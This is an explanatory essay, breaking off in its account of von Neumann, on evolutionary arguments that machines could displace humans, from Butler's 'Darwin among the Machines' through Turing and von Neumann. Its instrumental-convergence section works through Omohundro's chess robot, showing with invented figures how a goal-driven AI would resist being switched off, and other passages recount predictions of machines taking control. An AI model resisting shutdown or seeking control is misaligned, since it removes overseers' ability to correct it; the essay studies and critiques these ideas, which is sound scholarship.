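# Darwinian arguments about machines, from Samuel Butler to the deep learning pioneers

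## What it means to say that machines evolve

Darwinian arguments about machines hold that machines, or the software that runs on them, change over generations roughly as species do, and that people may be worse off as a result. The English novelist Samuel Butler published a version in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Others have revived the idea many times since, most recently some researchers who built modern neural networks.

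Versions of the argument differ but share a core. Machines come in different designs, and people, firms or the machines themselves copy some designs more often than others. A design can spread for reasons other than being good for people. So after enough rounds of copying, the designs that spread best make up most of the machine population, even if nobody wanted that outcome. In some versions humanity dies out or loses power. In others somebody survives, but without things that people value, such as leisure or conscious experience.

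It is hard to tell how much of this follows from Darwin's theory, and how much an author has to add, when the word "evolve" is vague. Biologists have a fairly exact test for whether something evolves.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin stripped Darwin's argument down to its logical skeleton. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three principles, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. Slightly reworded and reordered, they are:

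1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in build, physiology or behaviour.
2. Heredity: offspring resemble their parents in whatever affects how many offspring they leave.
3. Differential reproduction: some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others.

While all three conditions hold, the population changes because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. This change is natural selection in the broad sense. The *fitness* of a variant is the expected rate at which it leaves copies in a given environment. A *replicator* is anything that has copies and whose features affect how many there are.

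People who speak casually of machines evolving often overlook heredity, which is a condition for evolution. If a program sells a million copies because of one lucky advertisement, its successors do not inherit the luck, so its success does not affect later designs.

Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so either genes or culture will do. He also described a case without living things. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA molecules in a solution with the raw materials for more RNA and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying errors produced mutants, some of which copied faster. A variant's fitness always depends on its environment. One mutant, for example, resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0 minutes, so after twenty minutes a single mutant molecule would have about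 1,000 descendants and an ordinary one about 30. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

If molecules in a test tube qualify, products on a market probably do too. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet Lewontin's conditions, because products vary, most descend from earlier products, and customers' purchases decide which lines continue. But the conditions are easy to meet. An author who shows that some class of machines meets all three has shown that the population will change, and must still explain the direction of that change.

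### Who does the choosing

The direction of evolution depends on what determines which variants reproduce. In *artificial selection* people choose, as breeders do with cattle and dogs. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) points out that this works much faster than selection without a breeder, and gives the variety of dogs as an example.

Lewontin's conditions hold whether or not a breeder does the selecting, so artificial selection counts as a special case of natural selection in the broad sense. Boudry and Friederich regard the choice of label as a verbal matter. But the two kinds of selection produce very different results. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by refusing to breed from aggressive ones, and have made other dogs vicious because some owners wanted that. Darwin wrote that man selects for his own good, and nature for the good of the creature itself. Most of the dispute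 over machines is about whether they are selected for human benefit or for their own.

Darwin also described a middle case, which he called unconscious selection. People keep and breed the animals they like, and over many generations this changes the breed, although nobody planned the change. This may be the closest biological parallel to a technology market, where buyers and firms make deliberate choices but none of them chooses what the whole population of products will look like in fifty years.

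### Two types with different growth rates

A small calculation shows how selection affects the slower-growing type. Suppose there are two types of anything that gets copied, one growing by 3% a period and the other by 2%. The faster type starts as 1% of the population.

The ratio of fast to slow begins at 1 to 99 and rises each period by a factor of 1.03/1.02, a little under 1%. The two types become equally numerous when this factor has compounded to 99, after about 471 periods (ln 99 / ln(1.03/1.02)). By then the slower type has grown about 11,000-fold, but its share of the population has fallen from 99% to half.

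Now suppose resources can support only 100 units in total. Each period both types grow as before, and shortage then cuts both back in the same proportion until the total is 100 again. If the faster type has a share *p* of the population, the population as a whole would have grown by a factor of 1.02 + 0.01*p*. The cutback divides by that factor, so the slower type changes each period by

1.02 / (1.02 + 0.01*p*)

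which is below 1 whenever any of the faster type exists. The slower type loses about 0.01% in the first period, 0.5% a period around the point of equality, and nearly 1% a period towards the end.

| Period | Slower type, no cap | Faster type, no cap | Share of faster type | Slower type, total capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 100 | 717 | 19 | 2.6% | 97.4 |
| 471 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 50% | 50 |
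| 942 | 12.5 billion | 1.2 trillion | 99% | 1 |

The shares are the same with and without the cap. Lewontin made the same point with two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If their division times differ, selection occurs, though neither strain takes anything from the other. With the cap, the faster type also displaces the slower one. If humans are the slower type, they go extinct under the cap, whereas without it they keep a dwindling share of a vast economy. An argument that shows only a difference in growth rates has therefore not yet shown that humans would go extinct.

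The capped case assumes that the shortage falls on both types alike. If a rule reserved 50 units for the slower type, that type would stop shrinking at 50, and selection would continue only in the remainder. The case doesn't specify how long a period is, so the 471 periods could be years or days. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, stresses that the number of generations is what matters, and a generation of software can be very short.

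### The Malthusian equilibrium

That example assumed a cap without explaining why there would be one. The economist Thomas Malthus gave a reason to expect one in his essay on population, and Darwin arrived at natural selection by thinking about Malthus's argument.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 units of income a period, and each member needs 1 unit to stay alive and replace itself. With 500 members, income per head is 2, so the population grows. At 1,000 members, income per head is 1 and growth stops. If an invention doubles output, everybody is better off until the population reaches 2,000 and income per head is back at 1. The point where population growth has reduced income per head to subsistence is the *Malthusian equilibrium*. An economy reaches it only if population can grow faster than output for long enough to catch up, and if nothing else, such as a law or a preference for small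 families, holds the population down first.

Variation makes the equilibrium harsher. If one variant needs only 0.9 units because it spends nothing on music, it keeps multiplying when income per head is 1. This pushes income per head down towards 0.9, where the music lovers can no longer replace themselves. The same pressure falls on every expense that does not increase reproduction enough to offset it. Several later writers use this reasoning to argue that competition leads to the loss of human values. Each time, they add a premise to the core theory, since Lewontin was explicit that the theory does not include a struggle over scarce resources.

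### Three arguments that sound alike

People who describe their worries about AI in evolutionary terms may mean any of three mechanisms, and they often shift from one to another within a paragraph.

The argument described so far is about *selection among machines*. It requires a population in which machines are copied, the copies differ, and some succeed more than others. The machines need not have goals, just as Lewontin's RNA had none.

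*Training as an analogue of evolution* concerns changes within one system. To train a neural network, a program adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, step by step, to improve the network's score on some task. On this analogy, evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction but produced creatures that want food, sex and status, and that use contraception. Training for a score might likewise produce a system with aims other than the score. This argument does not depend on competition between systems, so a laboratory with no competitors, training a single network, would face the same problem. The two arguments overlap in genetic algorithms, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions and varies and copies the better ones. Even there, as Boudry and Friederich observe, human designers decide which systems to launch.

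*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different goals will share certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he set out to show that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

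In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) starts from a system that chooses whichever actions best serve its goal, whatever its internal design. Economists represent such a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. An unplugged robot wins no games, so staying plugged in becomes a subgoal. Money and computing power would improve its play, so it acquires them. It would play less chess if it also valued checkers, so it resists attempts to make it do so.

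To illustrate the first step with invented figures, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on, and has an even chance of being switched off by a technician. Doing nothing is worth 500 games. If resisting takes effort worth 10 games and raises the chance of staying on to 90%, it is worth 890. The robot therefore resists, although nobody made self-preservation part of its goal. If the designers had included a penalty worth 500 games for interfering with the technician, resisting would be worth 390, and the robot would leave the switch alone. Omohundro proposes a similar remedy, in which designers build in cooperative goals and societies provide laws and enforcement.

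The robot's behavior does not require a population, a competitor or a history of survivors. An animal avoids death because ancestors that did so left more descendants, but the robot avoids shutdown because it has worked out that being switched off would stop it from playing chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation of the paper, says that evolution and markets remove only weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a system that examines its own design can remove weaknesses nobody has exploited yet.

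The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) restated the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it "instrumental convergence". He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, noting that most people file their tax returns but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. His version also requires a goal that extends into the future, so the two mechanisms seem to predict different things. A robot whose only goal was to play until noon would have no reason to resist being switched off at one o'clock, while a creature bred by survival would resist at any hour. On Bostrom's account, software that can make exact duplicates of itself also has little reason to preserve a particular body, since a duplicate with the same goal would continue to pursue it.

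Critics have mostly attacked the step from "has a goal" to "reasons about its own off switch". *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University site, objects that an optimising algorithm has no meaning outside the search space that people define for it. That seems right about an ordinary chess program, which searches board positions and has no representation of its off switch. The objection is much weaker against a system that plans actions in the wider world and can represent its own shutdown as a possible outcome. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are chosen at random and asking what rationality alone would then favour. He found some biases, including one towards preserving one's present desires and another towards choices that leave less to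 chance. These biases are weaker than universal drives, but they support part of Bostrom's list.

The mechanisms can reinforce each other. Omohundro lists self-copying among the ways a system might protect itself, and if the copies differed in heritable ways that affected further copying, selection would begin among them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has also used the subgoal argument. But a remedy for one mechanism may not affect another. Ending competition between AI companies, for example, would remove much of the selection pressure but would not change the chess robot.

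### Five questions for every version

- What gets copied? It may be a physical machine, a design, a file or a whole firm, and selection can pull in opposite directions at different levels. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles outcopy normal ones inside the cell, while cells that hold only abnormal particles die.
- What varies, and where do the differences come from? Copying errors are blind and mostly small. Engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change and replace a whole design at once.
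- What does the selecting? A breeder, a crowd of customers, a war and a shortage of resources would each favour different machines.
- What do people lose? A falling share of a growing total is a different loss from extinction, and both differ from a future in which the survivors have given up whatever did not help them multiply.
- What remedy does the author propose? It could act on the copying, on the variation, on the selector or on the resource limit, and it has to act on the mechanism that the author's own argument relies on.

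## Samuel Butler and his Victorian contemporaries, 1863–1879

In July 1860, less than a year after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, his friend the American botanist Asa Gray explained natural selection to readers of *The Atlantic* by comparing species to boats. In his analogy, a man who fits a new rig or rudder to his old boat produces a variation. Boats wear out or sink, people choose the best sorts for each use, and over time one original boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between go extinct. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of Victorian ideas about self-reproducing machines, this is perhaps the first published comparison between machines and species.

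Gray noticed that his example lacked heredity. Boats would pass on their improvements, he wrote, "if boats could engender". But if a builder copies whichever boat sailed best last season, the new boat inherits the old one's features, which satisfies Lewontin's second condition. Gray also called the process natural selection, although people do the choosing. This hardly mattered for his purpose, since he was explaining animals and made no predictions about boats. Three years later Samuel Butler reversed the comparison and asked where machines were heading.

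Butler was a clergyman's son and a Cambridge graduate who had decided against a career in the Church. He left England in the autumn of 1859 to farm sheep in New Zealand, read Darwin there, and in December 1862 published a dialogue about him in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. The dialogue, reprinted in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), shows how well he understood the theory. His spokesman starts with local examples, describing how five hundred ewes soon become five thousand sheep, and how the settlers' cats multiply by eating quail until the quail run short and the weaker cats starve. He adds that offspring mostly resemble their parents but differ a little, and that some of the differences pass to the next generation. These are Lewontin's conditions, with Malthus's shortage added. Darwin came across a copy, admired its accuracy and tried to get a magazine to reprint it. Butler applied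 the theory to machines six months later, and he understood it well enough to know which part he was replacing.

### "Darwin among the Machines" (1863)

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863 as a letter to the editor, signed Cellarius. He begins with the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machines, and compares it with the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day. He argues that machines have changed far faster than animals and plants. Just as plants developed out of the mineral world and animals came after plants, Butler proposes, a new "mechanical kingdom" has sprung up in the last few ages, and people have so far seen only its early prototypes.

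He then looks for signs of descent. Some machines, he claims, have rudimentary organs, useless parts that survive from an ancestor, as the human appendix is often said to do. When a friend asked for an example, Butler pointed to the bump under the bowl of his tobacco pipe. Early pipes had a broad flat foot there for resting the hot bowl on a table without marking it. Smokers stopped using the foot, and it shrank. Watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Their small size is no sign of decline, since some of the lowest vertebrates were once far larger than their more highly organised living relatives. If everyone took to watches, clocks would go extinct like the early reptiles.

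Up to this point the letter is a playful piece of natural history. Butler then asks what kind of creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answers that people are building it. Every day they give machines more power and more devices for regulating themselves. The governor on a steam engine, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast, would be an example. He predicts that self-regulation will do for machines what intellect has done for humans, and that humans will eventually become the inferior race. He also describes the future machines as morally superior, with no jealousy, greed or shame, and with minds that are always calm.

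Butler expects that people will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thinks people will live rather well, probably better than in their present "wild state", because owners generally treat useful animals kindly. Even so, he ends by demanding war to the death, with every machine of every sort destroyed at once and the human race returned to its primeval condition.

### Why useful machines might end up in charge

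Butler puts the letter's most important claim in a list of research projects that he says he is too ignorant to undertake, so it is easy to miss. He writes that "subservience to the use of man" has played the part among machines that natural selection played among animals and plants. People keep and copy the machines that serve them and abandon the others. This is artificial selection, so it is strange that Butler expects it to produce machines that become people's masters.

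Butler never explains this in one place, but the letter contains the pieces of an explanation. A machine that needs less attention is more useful, so people favour machines that regulate themselves. A machine that could make other machines would be more useful still, and Butler expects people to work towards it because "man's interest lies in that direction". Each choice is sensible for whoever makes it, but after enough of them people have handed regulation and reproduction over to the machines, and those were the two things that kept people in charge. As in Darwin's unconscious selection, neither machines nor people have to intend the outcome.

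The explanation is incomplete, because a breeder can stop. Buyers of engines could refuse any design that weakened their control, and in 1863 Butler gives little reason why they wouldn't, beyond calling the human race "infatuated". He comes closest to giving one in his footnote about the pipe. He says there that human selection acts more promptly than natural selection, which is why machines have fewer useless parts than animals, but that man can make mistakes and nature, in the long run, never does. The claim about nature is doubtful, given how many species have died out. Human error is more relevant here, since breeders who misjudge what they will want in fifty years can go a long way in the wrong direction in that time.

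The phrase "the use of man" also doesn't distinguish between the people who profit from a machine and the people who tend it all day. A mill owner buys a machine because it pays, while the workers had no say in the purchase. Butler complains that more men every day are bound down "as slaves" to look after machines. That could be true even if every machine were perfectly subservient to somebody's use, as long as that person was not the one tending it.

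### Who makes the next machine

Butler sees one large limit on the danger, which is that machines cannot breed. They need people to produce their young, fuel them, repair them and rework their remains into new machines. He predicts that machines will treat people kindly because of this need. As a comparison, he imagines that every animal in Great Britain except man died while foreign trade was cut off. The loss of human life would be fearful, and machines without mankind would likewise be as badly off or worse.

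Butler contradicts himself, though, about how long machines will need humans. In one sentence the production of young machines "will remain always in our hands". A few lines later it remains there only until machines develop reproductive organs, which he thinks may happen, since machines already help to make machines and people would love to see "a fertile union between two steam engines". Domesticated humans can rely on kind treatment for good if the first sentence is right, but if the second is, the reason for the kindness will one day disappear. Butler doesn't say what would happen then. His comparison with livestock suggests that the kindness would end too, since a farmer keeps horses only as long as he has work for them.

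Machines can undergo selection without reproductive organs of their own. Spiegelman's RNA evolved even though it depended on an enzyme that the experimenters supplied, and machines can evolve in the same sense while people do all the copying. Without such organs, however, machines remain dependent on people, who make every new machine and can also stop making them. Butler's caveat therefore doesn't weaken the evolutionary part of his argument and bears only on whether people could still stop the process.

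Butler doubts that people could destroy all machines, but he says that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun. That inference is weak, because nobody could abolish wheat either, and few farmers think of themselves as its slaves. But the mutual dependence he describes does make his remedy harder to carry out. Although people are protected because machines need them, they also increasingly need machines, which protects the machines and makes them harder to get rid of with every year of delay.

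### Machines as limbs (1865)

Two years later Butler, who had by then moved back to London, attacked his own letter in an article called "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken night-work"), which *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865. He presents the article as the result of a late glass of whisky. He writes that "a previous correspondent of this paper" was mistaken to treat machines as creatures in their own right and to expect their triumph over mankind, and that a machine is instead an extra limb.

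Butler reaches this conclusion through a history of the body. Animals' limbs changed over millions of years through forces that the animals neither controlled nor noticed. Then, in his account, a wise monkey picked up a stick. Its descendants leaned on sticks until they walked upright, beat their younger brothers with them, and learnt to use them as levers. Since then people have added limbs on purpose. Butler describes an umbrella as an organ for keeping dry, says a man's memory "goes in a pocket-book", and calls a railway train a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once. He says bees also have a high civilisation, but it changes too slowly for anyone to see because they have never learnt to add limbs to their bodies.

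Selection also has a place in this version. Butler says that our ancestors acquired new limbs, which natural selection preserved and which "descended with modifications". But here the competitors are people or societies together with their tools, and a tool spreads because it helps the people who have it. *Babbage Meets Darwin* likens this to the biologist Richard Dawkins's "extended phenotype", the idea that an organism's genes have effects beyond its body, as when a beaver builds a dam. On this view, humanity cannot lose to its machines because they are part of it.

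Butler argues that the main varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor. A rich man in New Zealand can attach part of a steamship to himself and go to England whenever he likes, while a poor man's legs carry him only a short way. By this measure, the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. Butler is joking about the Rothschilds, but the joke contains a worry about who owns the machines, which is different from the worry in his first letter.

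The two accounts differ over a machine that spreads although its users do worse. A leg can't spread this way because it is passed on only when its owner has children, whereas a factory copies a machine in numbers that depend on sales. A model might sell in millions even if the people who bought it lived worse or had fewer children. The limb theory therefore suits a walking stick that a man cuts for himself much better than it suits mass-produced goods.

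Butler was pursuing both theories in 1865. On 1 July, four weeks before "Lucubratio Ebria" appeared, the London paper *The Reasoner* published "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the 1863 letter. Seven years later he gave each theory a spokesman in the same novel.

### "The Book of the Machines" (1872)

The narrator of *Erewhon* (1872) crosses a mountain range and finds a country whose people had destroyed their advanced machinery because of a learned treatise. The treatise, which fills most of the three chapters called "The Book of the Machines", revisits the arguments in the 1863 letter and fixes several of their weaknesses.

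He starts with reproduction, pointing out that other machines helped to make nearly every machine. No engine gives birth to an engine, but living things often reproduce with outside help or by a division of labour. Flowers need bees to pollinate them, and in an ant colony only some members breed. He compares a complicated machine to "a city or society" and looks for reproduction in the whole system of machines that make parts for machines. This is a better argument than the courtship of steam engines, since the danger no longer depends on a single machine that can copy itself. But people remain part of the system. A flower dies out if its only pollinator stays away, and he still has to explain why people wouldn't stay away from machines that threatened them.

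The treatise explains this by competition. It argues that animals improve because they struggle with one another, and that because machines cannot struggle, men do it for them. A man prospers by encouraging good machines and scrapping bad ones, and if he neglects this he falls behind his rivals and may be ruined. This fills a gap in the 1863 letter, where nothing prevented the breeder from stopping. In the treatise, any single manufacturer who stops will lose his trade to one who carries on. Usefulness to people still decides which machines multiply, but much of that usefulness lies in beating other people, and a whole society can gain much less from that than each of its members hopes to.

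The treatise then likens machines to parasites that have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". A parasite needs no plan, because a strain that exploits its host's habits better than others do leaves more copies. But the comparison holds only if people would be better off without machines, and the evidence for this is thin. The author complains that people spend "an incalculable amount of labour and time and thought" on making machines breed better. Sheep farmers also spend a great deal of labour on breeding sheep, and Butler, who had been one, knew that they did it for profit. To show that machines are parasites, he would have had to show that competition cancels the gains, so that everyone works harder without ending up better off. He had the materials for that argument but did not develop it.

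A second Erewhonian author then replies with the limb theory. In his *Preface to the Revised Edition* (1901), Butler names his second newspaper article as the basis for the end of the chapter. The second author welcomes machines as the way the human organism now advances, but he too sees a danger, in their effect on selection among people. Machines might "so equalise men's powers" that a weak body would no longer be a handicap. The human body might then degenerate until it was as rudimentary as the bump on Butler's pipe.

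In the story the first author wins the argument. The Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a limit they settle on after a long quarrel over whether to spare one kind of mangle, and they forbid further inventions. This is milder than the remedy of 1863, because old machines survive, and better targeted, because a ban on invention stops variation. But a ban in one country does nothing about competition from others. The policy is workable because Erewhon is isolated by the mountains that give the novel its subtitle, *Over the Range*. With industrial neighbours, Erewhon would have faced the same choice as the manufacturer with rivals.

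### Whether Butler meant it

Reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler was upset, and wrote to Darwin six weeks after the novel came out. His letter, published by the Darwin Correspondence Project as *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, calls the theory that machines will supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He explains that he first worked it out "for mere fun", and put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends Christianity through comparisons with the natural world. He had kept quiet about this partly because the novel already contained as much heresy as it could bear.

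In public he was more guarded. His *Preface to Second Edition* denies any wish to laugh at Darwin and describes the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". It adds that they would most naturally apply to a book he declines to name.

There are reasons to discount Butler's denial a little, even though it looks decisive. He was writing to a man he revered and feared he had insulted, and people in that position tend to disown what they wrote. He also gives one motive for inventing the theory and another for putting it in the novel, so the attack on the bishop doesn't explain the newspaper letter of 1863. And although he said the argument was without "a particle of serious meaning", he rewrote it twice in nine years and improved it each time, which suggests he took it somewhat seriously.

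Butler was more serious about the limb theory. A covering letter, printed just before *Darwin among the Machines* in his published notebooks, evidently refers to "Lucubratio Ebria", since it quotes a sentence from it. In the letter he says that he wrote hardly a sentence "without deliberation", and that he wrote on tea, not whisky. In the 1901 preface he adds that this view of machines led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, in which heredity is a kind of unconscious memory. He says he still believes that theory is sound. His recollections are not fully reliable, as he also places the second article "shortly after the first", though it came two years later. Still, he is unlikely to have traced his main scientific idea to something he considered a joke.

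Scholars still disagree about whether Butler set out to support Darwin or to criticise him. Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, notes that *Erewhon* is among the most admired English satires. The novelist E. M. Forster, who learnt from Butler's technique, praised him for muddling the actual with the impossible until the reader can't tell them apart.

Most likely, Butler never expected engines to rule the world but did think that tools evolve and change the people who use them. If the machine chapters contain a deliberate fallacy, he had already identified it in 1865, when he said that it was a mistake to "animalise" machines. On that account, the analogy holds for descent, variation and selection, but fails when it gives machines interests of their own and a side in a war. Later writers who borrowed the argument, including Alan Turing, who referred to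 Butler in 1951, needed a version that works without the fallacy, whether or not Butler was sincere.

### Alfred Marshall's learning machine (c. 1867)

A version of the argument without people in it already existed, though almost nobody knew of it. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of modern economics, read a paper called "Ye Machine" to the Grote Club, a small university discussion society. He was then a young Cambridge fellow who wanted to know how much of the mind a physical mechanism could account for. The paper was first published in 1994, and *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes its main passages.

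Marshall imagined a device with sensors, moving parts and, for a brain, a large number of wheels. Whenever two wheels turn at the same moment, the machine links them with a loose band. After that, when one wheel turns it tends to turn the other, unless something resists and the band slips. Each repetition tightens the band, so the machine learns by association. Suppose, to give an invented example, that one wheel turns when the machine senses a flame and another when it pulls back its arm. After a few burns, the first wheel will turn the second by itself, and the machine will withdraw from a flame before touching it. Marshall added that the machine could also learn from good and bad results of its actions.

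He then wrote that the machine might make others like itself, as in William Paley's thought experiment about a watch that produces watches. The descendants "may vary slightly, owing to accidental circumstances, from the parent". Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and have the best chance of staying active. Natural selection, which in his view needs only mechanical causes, "would thus be in full operation".

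Marshall's account is more exact than anything in Butler. The process it describes meets all of the conditions Lewontin set out a century later, provided that the machines that last longest also build the most copies. Variation arises by accident rather than from inventors, as it does in Butler, and no customer selects the machines. Marshall also distinguished selection among machines from learning by a single machine, which people still confuse.

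Marshall drew no alarming conclusion. He thought selection might help the machines cooperate and communicate ideas, and might even give them strong powers of sympathy and a moral character. This follows if machines that work together get more fuel than machines that work alone. But such sympathy would extend to useful partners, and it isn't clear that people would be among them. Marshall imagined a very powerful machine that discovered unknown laws of nature and dug its own coal in places where nobody had looked. In Butler's account, humans could count on good treatment because the machines needed stokers and mechanics, but Marshall's machine needs neither. Marshall was asking how minds work and did not discuss the fate of the human race.

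### George Eliot and a world without consciousness (1879)

George Eliot wrote about machines replacing the human race in her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), a set of essays by an imaginary scholar. In the chapter "Shadows of the Coming Race", he argues with his friend Trost, who is confident about the future. The scholar expects machines to acquire the means of "self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction", and to take the work of the less skilled first and that of the cleverest people later. He expects human beings, with nothing left to do, to grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" and finally die out.

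Butler believed that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. The two works overlap a great deal, but many of their ideas were already in circulation. Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication and later knew him personally, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, had published a discussion of whether animals are machines in 1877. When Trost asks where such notions come from, Eliot's narrator answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". Her chapter's title openly alludes to *The Coming Race*, an 1871 novel by her friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton. Butler had himself faced suspicion over that novel. *Erewhon* first came out anonymously, many readers took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel, and in the *Preface to Second Edition* Butler insisted that he had finished nearly all of it before he saw even an advertisement for *The Coming Race*.

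Eliot also raised a possibility that was not in Butler's letter, that the machines replacing humans might not be conscious. Butler's future machines have contented minds, so if humans lose their place, somebody still enjoys the result. Eliot's narrator suggests that consciousness may be an "idle parasite" on the work that a body does, and that machines would do the work better because they lacked it. The planet might then fill with beings that carry out changes as delicate as those of human language but feel nothing, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Human extinction would be only part of the loss, because nothing that came afterwards would be good for anyone. Bostrom described a very similar future 125 years later.

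Whether competition would have this effect depends on what consciousness does and what resources it uses. The narrator calls it "idle", but an idle trait may or may not use resources. If consciousness does nothing and uses no resources, selection would not remove it, any more than it removes the redness of blood, and it could persist in machines as a by-product of complicated thinking. If it is useful, for instance because it helps a creature weigh one danger against another, selection would preserve it. The silent planet follows only if consciousness uses resources that a competitor could put into reproducing, and if a machine can do the same work without it.

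## Machines that can reproduce: from Bernal to George Dyson, 1929–1997

Butler joked about steam engines courting but never settled whether machines would one day reproduce without people. In the following century, the question became a problem in mathematics.

### Bernal and Turing

In his short book *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal took Butler's idea of machines as limbs about as far as it will go. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) mentions space colonies and bionic implants among the book's topics. Bernal imagined that after an ordinary human life, a person's brain would move into a cylinder and connect to whatever sense organs and machinery its work required. Humanity might eventually split into two species, with the mechanised one living in space and the other staying on Earth in a kind of zoo, managed so well that its inhabitants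 would not notice their keepers.

This resembles Butler's picture of domesticated humans, except that the keepers were once human. But Bernal didn't describe machines that reproduce themselves. The inhabitants of his space colonies build more colonies, and every new mind still starts as a child.

The mathematician Alan Turing reached Butler's conclusion by a different argument in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave around 1951 on a BBC radio discussion programme. The heresy was that machines could think. Turing imagined a machine that learnt from experience, with a teacher who pressed one key for pleasure and another for pain. If people built such machines, he said, intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs, though they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers",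 since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

Turing kept Butler's conclusion that machines would take control but dropped most of the argument for it. In his talk, no machine leaves more copies than another, and the advantage comes from the fact that individual machines never lose what they learn. Turing also didn't explain why better thinkers would take control rather than only give better advice. Butler's reason was that people hand machines one task after another because each handover is useful.

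A year earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing had proposed selection as a way to build a learning machine. The experimenter would try one simple "child machine" after another, keeping the changes that worked. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection, although selection by an experimenter is artificial selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, since an experimenter who sees a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

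### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In a 1948 lecture, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann explained how a machine could reproduce. The lecture was published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951). He presented the design again in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. These appear in his *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which his colleague Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death.

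Von Neumann began by observing that a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes. In general, a machine that builds another seems to need a complete description of it, plus the equipment to carry the description out, so each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet animals produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

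To study this he imagined a container full of floating parts, of about a dozen kinds. Some are rigid girders, some contract like muscles, some weld or cut, and some handle signals. A machine in the container can catch parts and assemble them. His self-reproducing machine has three components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine.
- The copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it.
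- The controller, C, switches the other two on in the right order.

The description is a chain of girders that works like punched tape, where a side piece at a joint stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Suppose the machine A + B + C carries a description of A + B + C. Reproduction then takes three steps:

1. C switches on A, which follows the description and builds a new A + B + C.
2. C switches on B, which copies the description.
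3. C inserts the copy into the new machine and cuts the machine loose.

The result is a second machine with its own description, which can reproduce in the same way. The machine uses the description once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. The copying avoids an infinite regress. If the description had to specify everything in the offspring, including the offspring's own description, it would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C, and the machine copies that description into the offspring.

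A machine could in principle copy itself by inspecting itself and listing its parts and how they connect. Von Neumann thought this much harder than copying a chain link by link, because a machine's parts connect in all directions and it is difficult to track which ones are already listed.

None of the three components can reproduce by itself. In *Erewhon*, Butler had suggested looking for reproduction in a whole system of machines, and von Neumann gave an exact example of such a system.

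#### Why a change in the description is inherited

The machine can also have a fourth component, D, which does some other job and is included in the description. In an invented example, D makes spoons. A side piece falls off the description, and the part that specified a spoon now specifies a fork. The parent keeps making spoons because it is already built. Its offspring makes forks and carries the altered description, since the copier duplicates whatever it finds, so all later generations make forks too.

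If the parent's own D gets bent, the offspring is unaffected, because the constructor works from the description and ignores the parent's body. The effect of a random change therefore depends on where it happens:

| Place of the change | Usual result |
|---|---|
| The parent's A, B or C | The parent can no longer reproduce properly |
| The parent's D | The parent's product changes, and the offspring is normal |
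| The description of A, B or C | The offspring is sterile |
| The description of D | The offspring reproduces and passes the change on |

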